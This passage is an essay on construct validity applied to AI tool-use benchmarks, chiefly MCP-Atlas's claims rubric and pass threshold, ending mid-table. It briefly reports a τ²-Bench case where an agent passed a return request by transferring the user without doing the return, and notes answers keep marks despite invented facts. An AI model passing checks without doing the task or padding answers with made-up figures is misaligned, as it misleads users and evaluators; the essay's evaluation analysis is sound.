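# Construct validity and multi-step tool-use benchmarks: does a claims-rubric pass rate measure competency or luck?

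## What does it mean for a test to measure what it names?

In educational and psychological measurement, construct validity concerns the inference from a score to the attribute it is supposed to reflect, such as from marks on forty sums to "mathematical ability" or from ticked boxes on a questionnaire to "anxiety". Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for attributes that nobody can observe directly, and the people who build and study tests have argued about it ever since. AI developers make the same kind of inference when they run a system on a set of tasks and publish the number of successes as a measure of a general skill.

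One such skill is tool use. A language model on its own produces only text, but it becomes an agent when developers let it call tools in several steps before it answers. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as a calendar search or a database query, and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which either calls another tool or replies to the user. An agent's trajectory is the record of its calls and their results on one task. Models find and call many external tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an MCP server offers a set of these tools. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare agents on the same work.

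### From a pass rate to a competency

Suppose an agent passes 124 of a benchmark's 200 tasks, each of which needs several tool calls. Its pass rate of 62% describes how it did on those tasks, but hardly anyone runs a benchmark just to learn that. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of this kind, presents its pass rate as a measure of "tool-use competency". Competency in this sense also applies to requests the agent has never met and tools the benchmark lacks, and it is supposed to be the reason the agent passed. But the agent might have passed because it already knew the answers, because the marking was lenient, or because the selection of tasks happened to suit it. To say that one agent has more tool-use competency than another is therefore to infer a general attribute from behaviour on some tasks, and the pass rate alone cannot support that inference.

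The attribute being inferred is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Tool-use competency fits this definition if "agents" replaces "people". Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), had already applied the same principles to scores for groups, situations, institutions and objects. He counted any summary of consistent performance as a score, including performance on realistic simulations of work, so a pass rate is a score in his sense.

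Reliability is how far scores would repeat if someone carried out the measurement again. In *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter of the field's current handbook, the observed score is a proxy for the unobservable construct, and reliability is its consistency over replications of the procedure. What counts as a replication matters here. A tester could give an agent the same tasks a second time, or fresh tasks of the same kind, or could hand the same answers to another marker, and a score may hold steady under one of these changes and wobble under another. (Statisticians can estimate how much of the variation comes from each.)

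The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), written for American education policy, distinguishes reliability, which establishes that a test measures something consistently, from validity, which concerns what it measures. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint rulebook of the American associations for educational research, psychology and measurement in education (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity more formally as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. By this definition, a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself, and the *Standards* calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A 62% pass rate might be good evidence of how an agent handles short look-up requests but poor evidence of how it handles tools in general.

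### A repeatable score for the wrong attribute

A test can give the same score every time without measuring what its label claims. In an invented example, a tool-use test has 100 tasks and a flaw that its builders missed. A model with a good memory can answer 60 of the tasks without using a tool, and only the other 40 force it to look something up. Four agents take the test twice. The two middle columns split each agent's first total.

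| Agent | Passes on tasks answerable from memory (of 60) | Passes on tasks that require a tool (of 40) | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 8 | 62 | 61 |
| B | 40 | 16 | 56 | 57 |
| C | 32 | 18 | 50 | 49 |
| D | 18 | 26 | 44 | 45 |

The correlation between the two runs' totals is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Most test builders would accept that. But agent A, which ranks first in both runs, does worst of the four where a tool is required, and the correlation between the first run's totals and the tool-required passes is −0.98. Ten more runs would make the totals more stable but would not correct the ranking.

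The algebra of classical test theory, the oldest statistical model of test scores, makes the reason plain. It splits an observed score X into a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E, with reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

"True" is a misleading word. T is only the average score that the test-taker would get over endless replications, so it contains everything that recurs, wanted or not. Call the part due to the construct C and the recurring part due to anything else I. Then X = C + I + E, and if the three parts are uncorrelated,

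reliability = (Var(C) + Var(I)) / Var(X)

A reliability of 0.99 is compatible with any split between C and I, including one in which C contributes nothing. In the table, memory and tool skill are negatively correlated, which is why the ranking is reversed. The simplest case is a wrong answer key, which produces the same error at every replication and so reduces validity without reducing reliability.

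Reliability still matters because random error limits what a score can predict. If a pass rate varies widely from run to run, there is little point in asking which attribute explains any one result.

### Why no single yardstick settles the matter

For a long time psychologists checked a test by correlating its scores with an outside criterion, such as teachers' judgements of their pupils. Cronbach and Meehl had both served on the American Psychological Association committee that introduced the term "construct validity", and their paper explains when that method is not enough. An employer who wants to predict output on an assembly line can use a block-stacking test without caring about blocks, because the employer accepts output as the criterion. Sampling also works when the tasks are themselves the thing of interest, as in a typing test for typists. Construct validation becomes necessary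 when nobody accepts any criterion, or any list of tasks, as an adequate definition of the quality in question. Tool-use competency is surely such a quality, since nobody has an authoritative list of how competent each agent is.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate construct validation with a made-up test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no defence as a fact about palms. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a rival can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. In further findings, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with loss of mental efficiency under electric shock and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class, vocational aims or values. These near-zero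 correlations support the anxiety interpretation as much as the large ones do, because the ambition theory predicted otherwise.

This reasoning needs a theory, even a sketchy one, about what goes with the construct and what does not. Cronbach and Meehl call it a nomological network, meaning a set of laws that tie the construct to observable behaviour and to other constructs. People who hold different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a study that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. The same problem can arise with "tool-use competency". One person may take it to mean getting the right answer in the end, and another may take it to mean getting there without pointless or harmful calls. They can reasonably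 disagree about the validity of the same pass rate.

Measurement can begin before a theory is finished. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer partly because its readings agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved steadier than touch and fit better with melting points and gas pressures, and eventually it replaced touch as the standard. A benchmark could in principle develop in the same way.

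Cronbach and Meehl also wanted to estimate how valid a test is, rather than just call it valid or invalid, and they showed how correlations can put bounds on the answer. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with laboratory puzzles that call for some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a lower bound on the relevant share, though a tentative one, because the overlap might come from the part of the puzzles that is irrelevant to creativity. Creativity then accounts for somewhere between 36% and 84% of the test's reliable variance.

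They also accept evidence other than correlations. Watching students take a mathematics test, for example, may show that some fail because they misread the questions, in which case a low mark doesn't show that they lack mathematical ability. The effects of coaching are also evidence. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the higher score counts in the test's favour, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Developers do something similar to coaching when they train agents on tasks that resemble a benchmark.

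### Two ways for a score to go wrong

By the 1980s, validity was usually taught as three separate types (content, criterion and construct), as though one could stand in for another. Messick (1989), in *Validity*, his chapter for an earlier edition of the same handbook, argued that validity is a single question of what the scores mean and whether the evidence justifies acting on them. Content sampling and criterion correlations are both evidence on that question, but neither settles it. He treated validity as a matter of degree, and in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) he added that new findings can raise or lower it.

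Messick divides threats to validity into two kinds. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A school reading comprehension test that used only short news items would have this problem, because pupils also have to follow stories and instructions, so a high mark would show less than the test's name suggests.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, and it can raise or lower them. When a science test uses long, tangled sentences, poor readers who know the science lose marks, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. When some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, they gain marks that don't reflect their reading ability, which he calls construct-irrelevant easiness. Agent A's memory in the invented table is an example. Messick thought both threats were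 at work in every assessment, so the question is how much they affect the scores.

Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on what the construct includes, and Messick admits that people will disagree about this. Skill in explaining mathematics is noise in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers wanted schools to develop. Similarly, an agent that writes a clear final answer may gain marks for its prose. A critic can call that contamination, while a defender can reply that reporting what the tools returned is part of using them. Statistics cannot settle the dispute until someone defines the construct.

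### Five kinds of evidence

AERA, APA and NCME group the evidence relevant to an interpretation under five headings. They treat validity as a single concept, so the headings are types of evidence rather than types of validity.

- Test content: whether the tasks represent the domain that the name of the construct marks out. Test builders usually write a specification of the domain and ask experts how well the tasks cover it.
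- Response processes: whether test-takers arrive at their answers in the way the interpretation assumes. A test of mathematical reasoning is in trouble if pupils apply a memorised procedure that works only on these items. The heading also takes in the markers, who may drift from the criteria and reward neat handwriting.
- Internal structure: whether the pattern of results across tasks fits the theory. If the construct is a single attribute, success on one task should tend to go with success on others. High internal consistency is not good in itself, as Cronbach and Meehl had already warned; it helps only where the theory calls for it.
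- Relations to other variables. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a difference from measures of other constructs. Predictions of later performance outside the test belong under this heading as well.
- Consequences of testing, though only some of them. If an employment test leads a firm to hire fewer people from one group, that bears on validity when the cause is a needless reading requirement, and it does not when the test has correctly found differences in a skill the job needs.

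The last heading has caused the most argument. Messick included social consequences in validity because he held that a label such as "competence" already carries a value judgement. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers both support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. He considers these concerns incompatible and argues that combining them has harmed both theory and practice. Separating them has some appeal for benchmarks. Even if a pass rate reflects tool-use competency, whether a hospital should pick its software by that rate also depends on costs and alternatives, which a study of the test can't establish.

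Not every test needs all five kinds of evidence. Which ones it needs depends on what it is claimed to measure, and for tool use that claim is ambiguous. AERA, APA and NCME allow that some constructs concern only whether the test-taker solved the problem, by whatever route, and evidence about process is then irrelevant. If "tool-use competency" is a construct of that type, an agent that guesses well is competent. Most people would probably resist that reading, because the name refers to an activity and not just to a result. Benchmark makers who do mean the activity have to show that it occurred.

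### The chain from answer to decision

The five headings show a tester where to look, but not in what order. Kane (2013) supplied an order in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The tester first sets out every claim that lies between a performance and the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, then examines whether each claim holds. These claims usually form a chain of four inferences. For the agent with the 62% pass rate, they would run as follows.

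Scoring turns the agent's answer into a mark, and it depends on a sensible marking rule that the marker applied correctly. Generalization uses the marks on these 200 tasks, in this run, to estimate the rate the agent would average over all tasks of the same kind and over many runs. Extrapolation uses that average to predict how well the agent would use tools outside the test, where requests may be vaguer and the tools less orderly. Decision uses that prediction to choose an action, such as a company giving the agent access to its accounts.

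Each inference can fail while the others hold. Ten thousand tasks would support generalization much better than 200, but they wouldn't help with extrapolation if they all shared the same artificial features. Even flawless marking doesn't justify generalizing from a tiny sample of tasks. Under the *Standards*, a user who draws conclusions from a score beyond those its developers supported must supply the missing evidence. This applies to a company that uses a published pass rate to forecast results in its own accounts department.

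Critics have found Kane's scheme both incomplete and too generous. Messick noticed that an early application of it, to a test that placed students in either remedial algebra or calculus, listed seven assumptions but none about how the marks combined. A total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, which may or may not be acceptable in someone about to start calculus. A pass rate also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychologist and persistent critic of mainstream validity theory, complained in a review of the handbook's previous edition that Kane's approach could support any interpretation of a score with any kind of warrant. He doubted that it had much to do with measurement.

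### Must the attribute exist?

Borsboom's own position, set out with Mellenbergh and van Heerden in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), is far stricter. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Their definition leaves out networks, bodies of evidence and social consequences. These may help someone find out whether a test is valid, but Borsboom and colleagues had already complained that theorists kept answering that question, or the question of when to use a test, instead of the simpler question of what "valid" means.

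On the causal view, for example, a mercury thermometer was a valid measure of temperature from the start, because temperature existed and made the mercury expand, whatever anyone then knew about heat. On the view of Messick and the *Standards*, the interpretation of its readings became more valid as the evidence grew. Validity is therefore a fact about the world on the first view and a judgement about the evidence on the second, and such a judgement can be well supported and still turn out wrong.

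For a tool-use benchmark, the causal definition requires that agents have some property, to varying degrees, that makes them pass more or fewer tasks. It is not obvious that such a property exists. Choosing a suitable tool, filling in its inputs and recovering from an error message might be separate abilities, and two agents could both reach 62% with quite different mixtures of them. "Tool-use competency" would then be a summary of the passes and so could not be their cause. Cronbach and Meehl were more lenient. They allowed that a young construct may be little more than a summary of behaviours that tend to occur together, provided that it predicts behaviour nobody has yet observed and that the investigator gives it up when those predictions keep failing.

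Experiments could narrow the gap, and they are easier to run on agents than on people because a researcher can copy an agent. The researcher can train one copy to choose and call tools better, then check whether its pass rate rises. The researcher can also try to change only a copy's memorised facts, or only its writing style, and check whether the rate stays the same. Training rarely alters just one thing, so the results would be open to dispute, but they would give much more direct evidence about cause than a ranking of different agents does.

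If no single attribute were found, the label might be at fault rather than the tasks. Markus's *Four Takes on Construct Validity* lists, among the rival theories, a 2017 proposal by Slaney to shift the focus of construct validity from the attribute to the term people use for it. Under that proposal, the label "tool-use competency" could itself create a validity problem, which a benchmark's makers could reduce by choosing a narrower name, without changing any task or mark.

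## How does a claims rubric turn an answer into a pass?

Scoring is the first link in Kane's chain, and MCP-Atlas scores only the agent's final written answer. A language model judge compares the answer with a claims rubric, which lists the facts (claims) a correct answer must contain. The judge marks each claim separately, and a short formula turns the marks into a pass or a fail.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 tasks written by people. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They first described the benchmark in January 2026 and revised their paper in May. The tasks run on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools, including web search, maps, databases, share prices and code execution. Scale AI has published half of the tasks and holds back the rest, partly to detect when a model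 has trained on the public ones.

In each task the agent receives one request in everyday language, which doesn't name any tools and normally takes three to six tool calls to fulfil. It also receives 10 to 25 tools. Some are necessary, and others are distractors, which are plausible but unneeded and often come from the same servers as the necessary ones. The task's author also writes a reference trajectory, the shortest series of calls that solves the task, which Scale AI uses for diagnosis but not for scoring. Finally, each task has a list of claims, 4.7 on average.

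The judge gives each claim 1 if the answer states it correctly, 0.5 if the answer covers it in part, and 0 if it is missing or wrong. For a task with n claims and marks m₁ to mₙ,

coverage = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n, and the task passes if coverage ≥ 0.75.

Bandi and colleagues chose 0.75 as the point at which an answer meets the core of the request despite minor omissions. Both versions of the paper use this threshold, but their scores are not comparable because the judge and the testing conditions changed. In one place, the January version requires coverage above 0.75, but in its results and on Scale AI's leaderboard page, a score of exactly 0.75 passes. The difference matters because many answers can score exactly 0.75.

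### One request, five claims

Scale AI has published one task in full, with marked answers from two models. The user is researching advertising and wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman, plus the start date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" among those begun between 2015 and 2023. The agent has 15 tools available but needs only three. The other twelve are distractors, although the design calls for five to ten. In the reference trajectory, the agent searches arXiv, an archive of research papers, then searches the workspace app Notion for an advertising database and queries it.

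The table gives the published marks for GLM 4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and for OpenAI's GPT-5. The last column gives marks for an imagined answer that reports only one of the three campaigns tied for first place.

| Claim | Call that supplies the fact | GLM 4.5 | GPT-5 | Imagined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the 2024 paper | arXiv search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstract of the paper | arXiv search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
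| Three campaigns tie at 15% engagement | Notion query | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Start dates of the three campaigns | Notion query | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Localities of the three campaigns | Notion query | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Coverage** | | **0.4 (fail)** | **1.0 (pass)** | **0.6 (fail)** |

GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the wrong place, a store of notes about a construction company, and told the user it could find no campaign data. GPT-5 gave an international campaign that started in September 2017 as its main answer and mentioned the other two campaigns in a closing note. Without that note, its answer would match the imagined one. A lenient judge might give half a mark for the tie, because the 15% is right, but coverage would still be only 0.7.

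Whether the imagined answer deserves to fail is debatable. The user asked about one campaign and got one that does have the highest engagement rate, but someone about to compare campaigns would want to know that three of them tied. Under the rubric, the outcome depends on how the task's author divided the facts into claims. If the author had left out the separate claim about the tie and kept the other four, the same answer would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75 and pass.

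The claims also pass or fail in groups. GLM 4.5 lost three of the five because it never queried one database, and an agent that missed the paper would lose the other two. Bandi and colleagues call their claims "independently verifiable", and a judge can check each one without reading the others. But as test items, they are no more independent than five questions about the same paragraph. This task is closer to two items than to five, and the campaign half counts for more only because the task's author drew three claims from it. The benchmark's claims, about 4,700 in all, provide considerably fewer than 4,700 separate pieces of evidence about tool use.

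Stricter rules for writing claims would only partly help. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, requires that no two criteria overlap, so a fact can't earn credit twice. The dates and localities of the campaigns are different facts, so they would satisfy that requirement, but an agent that never opened the database would still miss both.

### What 0.75 demands of short and long lists

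Claims are marked in half-points, so coverage can take only certain values, and on many tasks the lowest passing coverage is above 0.75. A task with n claims has 2n half-points. An answer needs at least 1.5n of them, rounded up to a whole number, so the lowest passing coverage is ⌈1.5n⌉ / (2n).

| Claims in the task | Marks needed | Effective bar | Claims the answer can miss entirely | Chance of passing if each claim has an 80% chance |
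|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 51% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 74% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 66% |
| 7 | 5.5 | 0.79 | 1 | 58% |

The last column is a made-up example. It assumes that the claims are independent and that the agent has an 80% chance of getting each one fully right and otherwise gets no credit for it. This agent passes about half of the three-claim tasks but about four-fifths of the four-claim tasks. Adding a fourth claim of average difficulty could therefore make a three-claim task easier to pass. If all the claims in a task came from one query and were either all right or all wrong, the agent would pass 80% of the time, however many claims there were. So a task's difficulty depends on how many claims it has and how strongly they depend on each other, as well as on what the agent has to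 do with the tools.

EvalScope's *MCP-Atlas*, a page about running the public tasks in other software, shows a three-claim task of this kind. The user has built some website components and asks which dependency version the one with the fewest lines of code requires. The claims are that the shortest component is AspectRatio, that it uses a certain package, and that the required version of that package is ^1.0.3. A reply that gave only the version would answer the question but score 0.33 for coverage. Naming the component as well would raise the score to 0.67, which is still a fail. The reply would pass, with 0.83, only if the judge also gave half a mark for the package it didn't name.

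The rubric rewards an agent for reporting intermediate facts that the user did not request. A defender could reply that a good answer shows its basis, and that most current agents probably write far more than a bare version number anyway.

### Where the partial credit goes

Bandi and colleagues describe the rubric as awarding partial credit. Coverage does, but the headline pass rate discards most of that credit. An answer passes if its coverage is at least 0.75, so 0.7 counts the same as 0, and 0.75 counts the same as 1.0. Suppose one agent scores 0.7 on each of two tasks, while another scores 1.0 and 0. The first agent has the higher mean coverage, 0.7 against 0.5, but passes neither task, while the second passes one.

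Something like this happened in the January results. OpenAI's o3 Pro had a mean coverage of 66.9%, against 61.7% for GPT-5, yet it passed slightly fewer tasks, 43.6% against 44.5%. With a threshold of 0.65, o3 Pro leads instead, by 54.8% to 54.2%. The differences in pass rate are small enough to be noise, but the original pass-rate ranking doesn't reflect o3 Pro's five-point lead in coverage.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how agents respond to bad advice from users, ran MCP-Atlas with a rule that a task passes only when the answer covers every claim, but reported mean coverage instead of a pass rate. Claude Opus 4.8 covered 80.0% of claims on average without bad advice. Scale AI's leaderboard lists 82.2% for the same model, but that is the share of tasks passed, so the similar figures should not be read as a replication.

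*FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research with 123 questions and 701 criteria, reports three scores. One is the share of criteria met, another weights the criteria by importance, and the strictest counts a question only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Experts set the weights, whereas MCP-Atlas counts every claim equally within its task. In the advertising task, for example, the paper's title counts as much as its abstract, even though the user asked for the abstract and not the title.

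### What an answer can get away with

The judge checks for required facts, so an answer gains marks for including them but loses none for adding false claims. If GPT-5 had also told the user that the winning campaign cost two million dollars, a figure not in the database, it would have kept its five marks. An error in a required fact does lose marks, but an invented cost could matter more than a missing locality to a user who acts on the answer. *Beyond Fluency* addresses this with negative criteria, which deduct points when a specified error appears. These only cover errors the rubric writer foresaw, so they would miss the two million dollars unless someone had guessed that a model might make up a cost.

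The judge's instructions in the revised MCP-Atlas paper also allow a number to match if it is within 5% of the correct value. For the engagement rate of 15%, anything from 14.25% to 15.75% would match. This tolerance makes sense for quantities like distances, which two map services might report slightly differently. It would be far too loose for a year, since 5% of 2017 is about a century, so the judge has to distinguish quantities from numbers used as labels.

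The sources differ on what the judge sees. In the revised paper, the prompt contains only the claim and the agent's answer. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, the judge also receives the user's original request and guidance on awarding marks. The page may be out of date, since it still names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge even though it announces an April 2026 upgrade to the judge. The difference could affect borderline answers. A judge that sees the advertising user's request for a single campaign may mark the imagined answer more leniently than one that sees only that the answer omits two of the three start dates in the claim.

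### Would another threshold change the ranking?

In the January paper, Bandi and colleagues tested the 0.75 threshold by recalculating the pass rates of 13 models at 0.65 and 0.85. The rates changed a good deal. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the time, passed 71.4% of tasks at 0.65, 62.3% at 0.75 and 53.8% at 0.85. The order of the models hardly changed. They reported Spearman rank correlations of at least 0.98 between every pair of thresholds, where 1 means an identical order. (Recalculating from the published pass rates gives 0.978 for one pair, which makes no practical difference.) They concluded that the benchmark reliably distinguishes models whatever the threshold.

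That conclusion is partly right. If one model is far ahead of another, moving the threshold by a tenth won't reverse their order. But the 13 models' pass rates ranged from 3.4% to 62.3%, and with a spread that wide almost any sensible rule would produce a similar order. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65 also changes nothing for tasks with one, two or four claims. A four-claim task, for example, still needs three marks, because two and a half give only 0.625.

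The revised paper has a harder test, with 20 models whose scores are mostly closer together and thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. The rank correlation between the 0.50 and 0.75 thresholds is still high, at 0.965, but some models move a long way in the ranking.

| Model | Pass rate (rank) at 0.50 | Pass rate (rank) at 0.75 | Pass rate (rank) at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.6% (3rd) | 82.2% (1st) | 71.2% (1st) |
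| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% (1st) | 78.2% (3rd) | 61.8% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% (2nd) | 75.3% (6th) | 56.4% (6th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% (7th) | 70.6% (7th) | 48.9% (11th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% (9th) | 69.5% (10th) | 55.0% (7th) |

GPT-5.4's pass rate falls by almost 22 points when the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.90, twice the drop for Meta's Muse Spark. Apparently GPT-5.4 often gets most of a task right but leaves something out. Users who can fill small gaps might not mind, but those who need complete answers would prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it ranks below GPT-5.4 on the official measure. Bandi and colleagues call the threshold "a reporting decision rather than a scoring decision", and that decision determines which of these two models ranks higher.

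Stable ranks also can't show that the ranking reflects tool use, because every threshold is applied to the same answers, claims and marks. If some models gain marks because they write fuller answers or the judge favours them, they will tend to benefit at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. Varying the threshold therefore tests only one of the arbitrary choices in the scoring rule.

### Why score the answer at all?

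The main attraction of a claims rubric is that it gives credit for any route to the right facts. An agent can call tools in an unexpected order, recover from a mistake or find a source that the task's author overlooked, and still pass. Function-call matching lacks this advantage because it compares the agent's calls with a reference list. *UniToolCall* (2026) uses a typical version, which checks each tool's name and input values. Its strict score is zero if any call is flawed, and its flexible score is the share of correct calls. In the advertising task, an agent that got Castleman's abstract by fetching a web page instead of searching arXiv would lose marks under either score, although the user would receive the same text.

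A state check, in which software inspects the database or files after the agent has acted, also allows for different routes. According to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), several benchmarks adopted this method because more than one series of calls can meet the same goal. It suits tasks in which the agent has to change something. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of work in desktop software, compared its hard-coded state check with a language-model judge on the same 120 trajectories. The state check agreed with human verdicts on 113 of them and the judge on 95. The judge's disagreements were often due to entries in the wrong spreadsheet cell, which look nearly right on screen.

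But a state check can pass an agent that has done nothing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) reports a case from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. A user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the expected database was also unchanged. State checks would have the same problem with nearly every task in MCP-Atlas, because the tasks ask agents to retrieve information, not change it. Notion would look the same whether an agent found all the campaign data or none of it, so it is natural to check the answer instead.

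Bandi and colleagues decided against writing a separate checking program for each MCP-Atlas task. They argue that this is too expensive at their scale, and that comparable benchmarks which rely on such programs have fewer than 250 tasks. They also rejected having a language model give a single verdict on the whole answer, because long and short answers with the same facts might receive different verdicts. LiveMCPBench uses this kind of judge, and Vaghasiya and colleagues found that its default software also has a model write new criteria for each task on every run, so identical answers can be judged by different standards. A fixed list of claims avoids that problem but doesn't prevent marking errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues found wrong verdicts under every method they examined, in 9.8% to 30.5% of tasks depending on the benchmark.

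A grader can also check the answer and the route together without requiring one exact series of calls. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) does this for simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Its software recalculates what the correct calls would have returned. The answer must then contain every necessary value, and any value of a kind the software checks, such as a price or date, must be supported by those results, the request or simple calculations from them. This check could therefore catch an invented campaign cost. Checking the answer alone accepted 49.4% of 1,040 trajectories. Also requiring the right tools, the right inputs and, where the task called for a change, the right final state lowered the share to 41.5%, so about one in six of the accepted answers came from a trajectory that failed the fuller check.

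## What is tool-use competency, and how much of it do the tasks cover?

Even perfect marking would show only how an agent did on the 1,000 tasks in MCP-Atlas. Judging how much of tool-use competency those tasks cover requires a definition of it, and Bandi and colleagues don't give one, although the phrase is in their title. Their other remarks suggest different meanings. They limited each task to one request "to isolate core tool-use competency", which suggests a single ability behind success on many tasks. They also wanted the servers to form "a representative sample of the MCP ecosystem", which sounds more like a survey of a field of work. They also observe that as competency improves, a larger share of failures comes from poor final answers. Competency in that sense seems to exclude writing the final answer, although the benchmark scores only that answer.

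### Trait, domain or label

Tool-use competency could be a latent trait, an unobservable property of an agent that causes it to succeed with many different tools. Borsboom's definition of validity requires an attribute of this kind. Evidence for the trait would be that agents that do well with databases also do better with calendars than their general ability predicts, and that training on some tools helps with others. Given that evidence, the tasks wouldn't need to resemble all of tool use, just as a thermometer needn't resemble the things whose temperature it measures. A critic who lists what a benchmark leaves out would also have to show that agents' skill at the missing parts differs from their skill at the rest.

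Tool use could instead be a domain, a defined body of work from which a tester draws tasks. Competency is then the share of that work an agent would get right, whether through one ability or several. The tester has to decide what the domain includes and how much weight each part deserves, then sample tasks accordingly. Omissions then count directly against a test, because the missing parts belong to what it is meant to measure.

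The phrase could also be a label for whatever MCP-Atlas scores. The marks would then need to be accurate and repeatable, and coverage would not be a problem, but the score would not be evidence about any other task. Oddly, it would also mean that Scale AI changed the construct when it changed the judge and the testing conditions between January and May, so the two versions of the paper would report different competencies under one name.

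Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a definition must explain how a concept "either causes or is defined by observable phenomena". This allows a concept to be either a trait or a domain, but benchmark makers have to choose between them because they need different evidence.

### From a broad idea to an explicit one

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe what tends to happen when nobody chooses. People merge a construct with its operationalization, the concrete procedure that stands in for it. One of their examples is socioeconomic status. A researcher who uses recorded income as a stand-in has adopted a measurement model:

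status = income, and income = recorded income

The model status = income is clearly doubtful once it is written out, because it leaves out wealth, education and occupation. For example, it gives too low a status to an artist with large savings and a small income. Anyone who reads a pass rate as competency assumes a model of the same form, competency = pass rate, usually without writing it down.

Jacobs and Wallach would test such a model for reliability and for seven aspects of validity. The aspect closest to coverage is content validity. To assess it, they ask whether people dispute what the construct means, whether the procedure includes everything relevant and nothing else, and whether it combines the parts in the way the construct does. They also argue that many disputes over fairness metrics are about what fairness means, and the same may be true of tool-use benchmarks. Someone might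 prefer state checks to claims rubrics for a technical reason, or because they think using a tool means getting something done, while the other side thinks it means finding something out.

Wallach and colleagues separate these disputes by dividing measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a phrase. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which specifies what a tester should observe and how to combine the observations. Instruments, such as tasks and scoring rules, apply that definition and produce the measurements. Machine-learning researchers often seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, MATH was designed with "problem-solving abilities" in mind and FrontierMath with AI's potential contributions to research in mind, yet people use both to measure mathematical reasoning.

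*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a format for the missing level, a "concept spec" made of patterns with slots to fill. A rough pattern for tool use might have three slots: what the agent does to data (such as reading or changing it), how it gets its tools (such as receiving them or having to find them), and how the user communicates (such as making one request or answering questions along the way). People who use agents at work could argue about these slots without reading any code, which Wallach and colleagues see as one advantage of keeping the definition separate.

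### Ten components in five benchmarks

A domain definition could also start from what an agent has to do to handle a request from start to finish. Four other benchmarks help show what MCP-Atlas might have included.

In the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), both the agent and the simulated customer operate tools. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent must leave the database in the correct final state and tell the user all essential information, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* compares the structure of an agent's calls with the expected calls, and includes requests on which the agent should abstain. Its fourth version adds web search and memory, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. Toolathlon, introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), has 108 tasks across 32 applications,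 and *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 127 tasks on five servers. Both use state checks for scoring.

In the table, "yes" means tasks regularly require the component, and an agent that handles it badly can fail the task. "Partly" means they require only part of it, or require it only when the need arises. "No" means the component doesn't affect the score. These are judgements about each benchmark's design, and a few cells are open to dispute.

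| Component | MCP-Atlas | τ²-Bench | BFCL v4 | Toolathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
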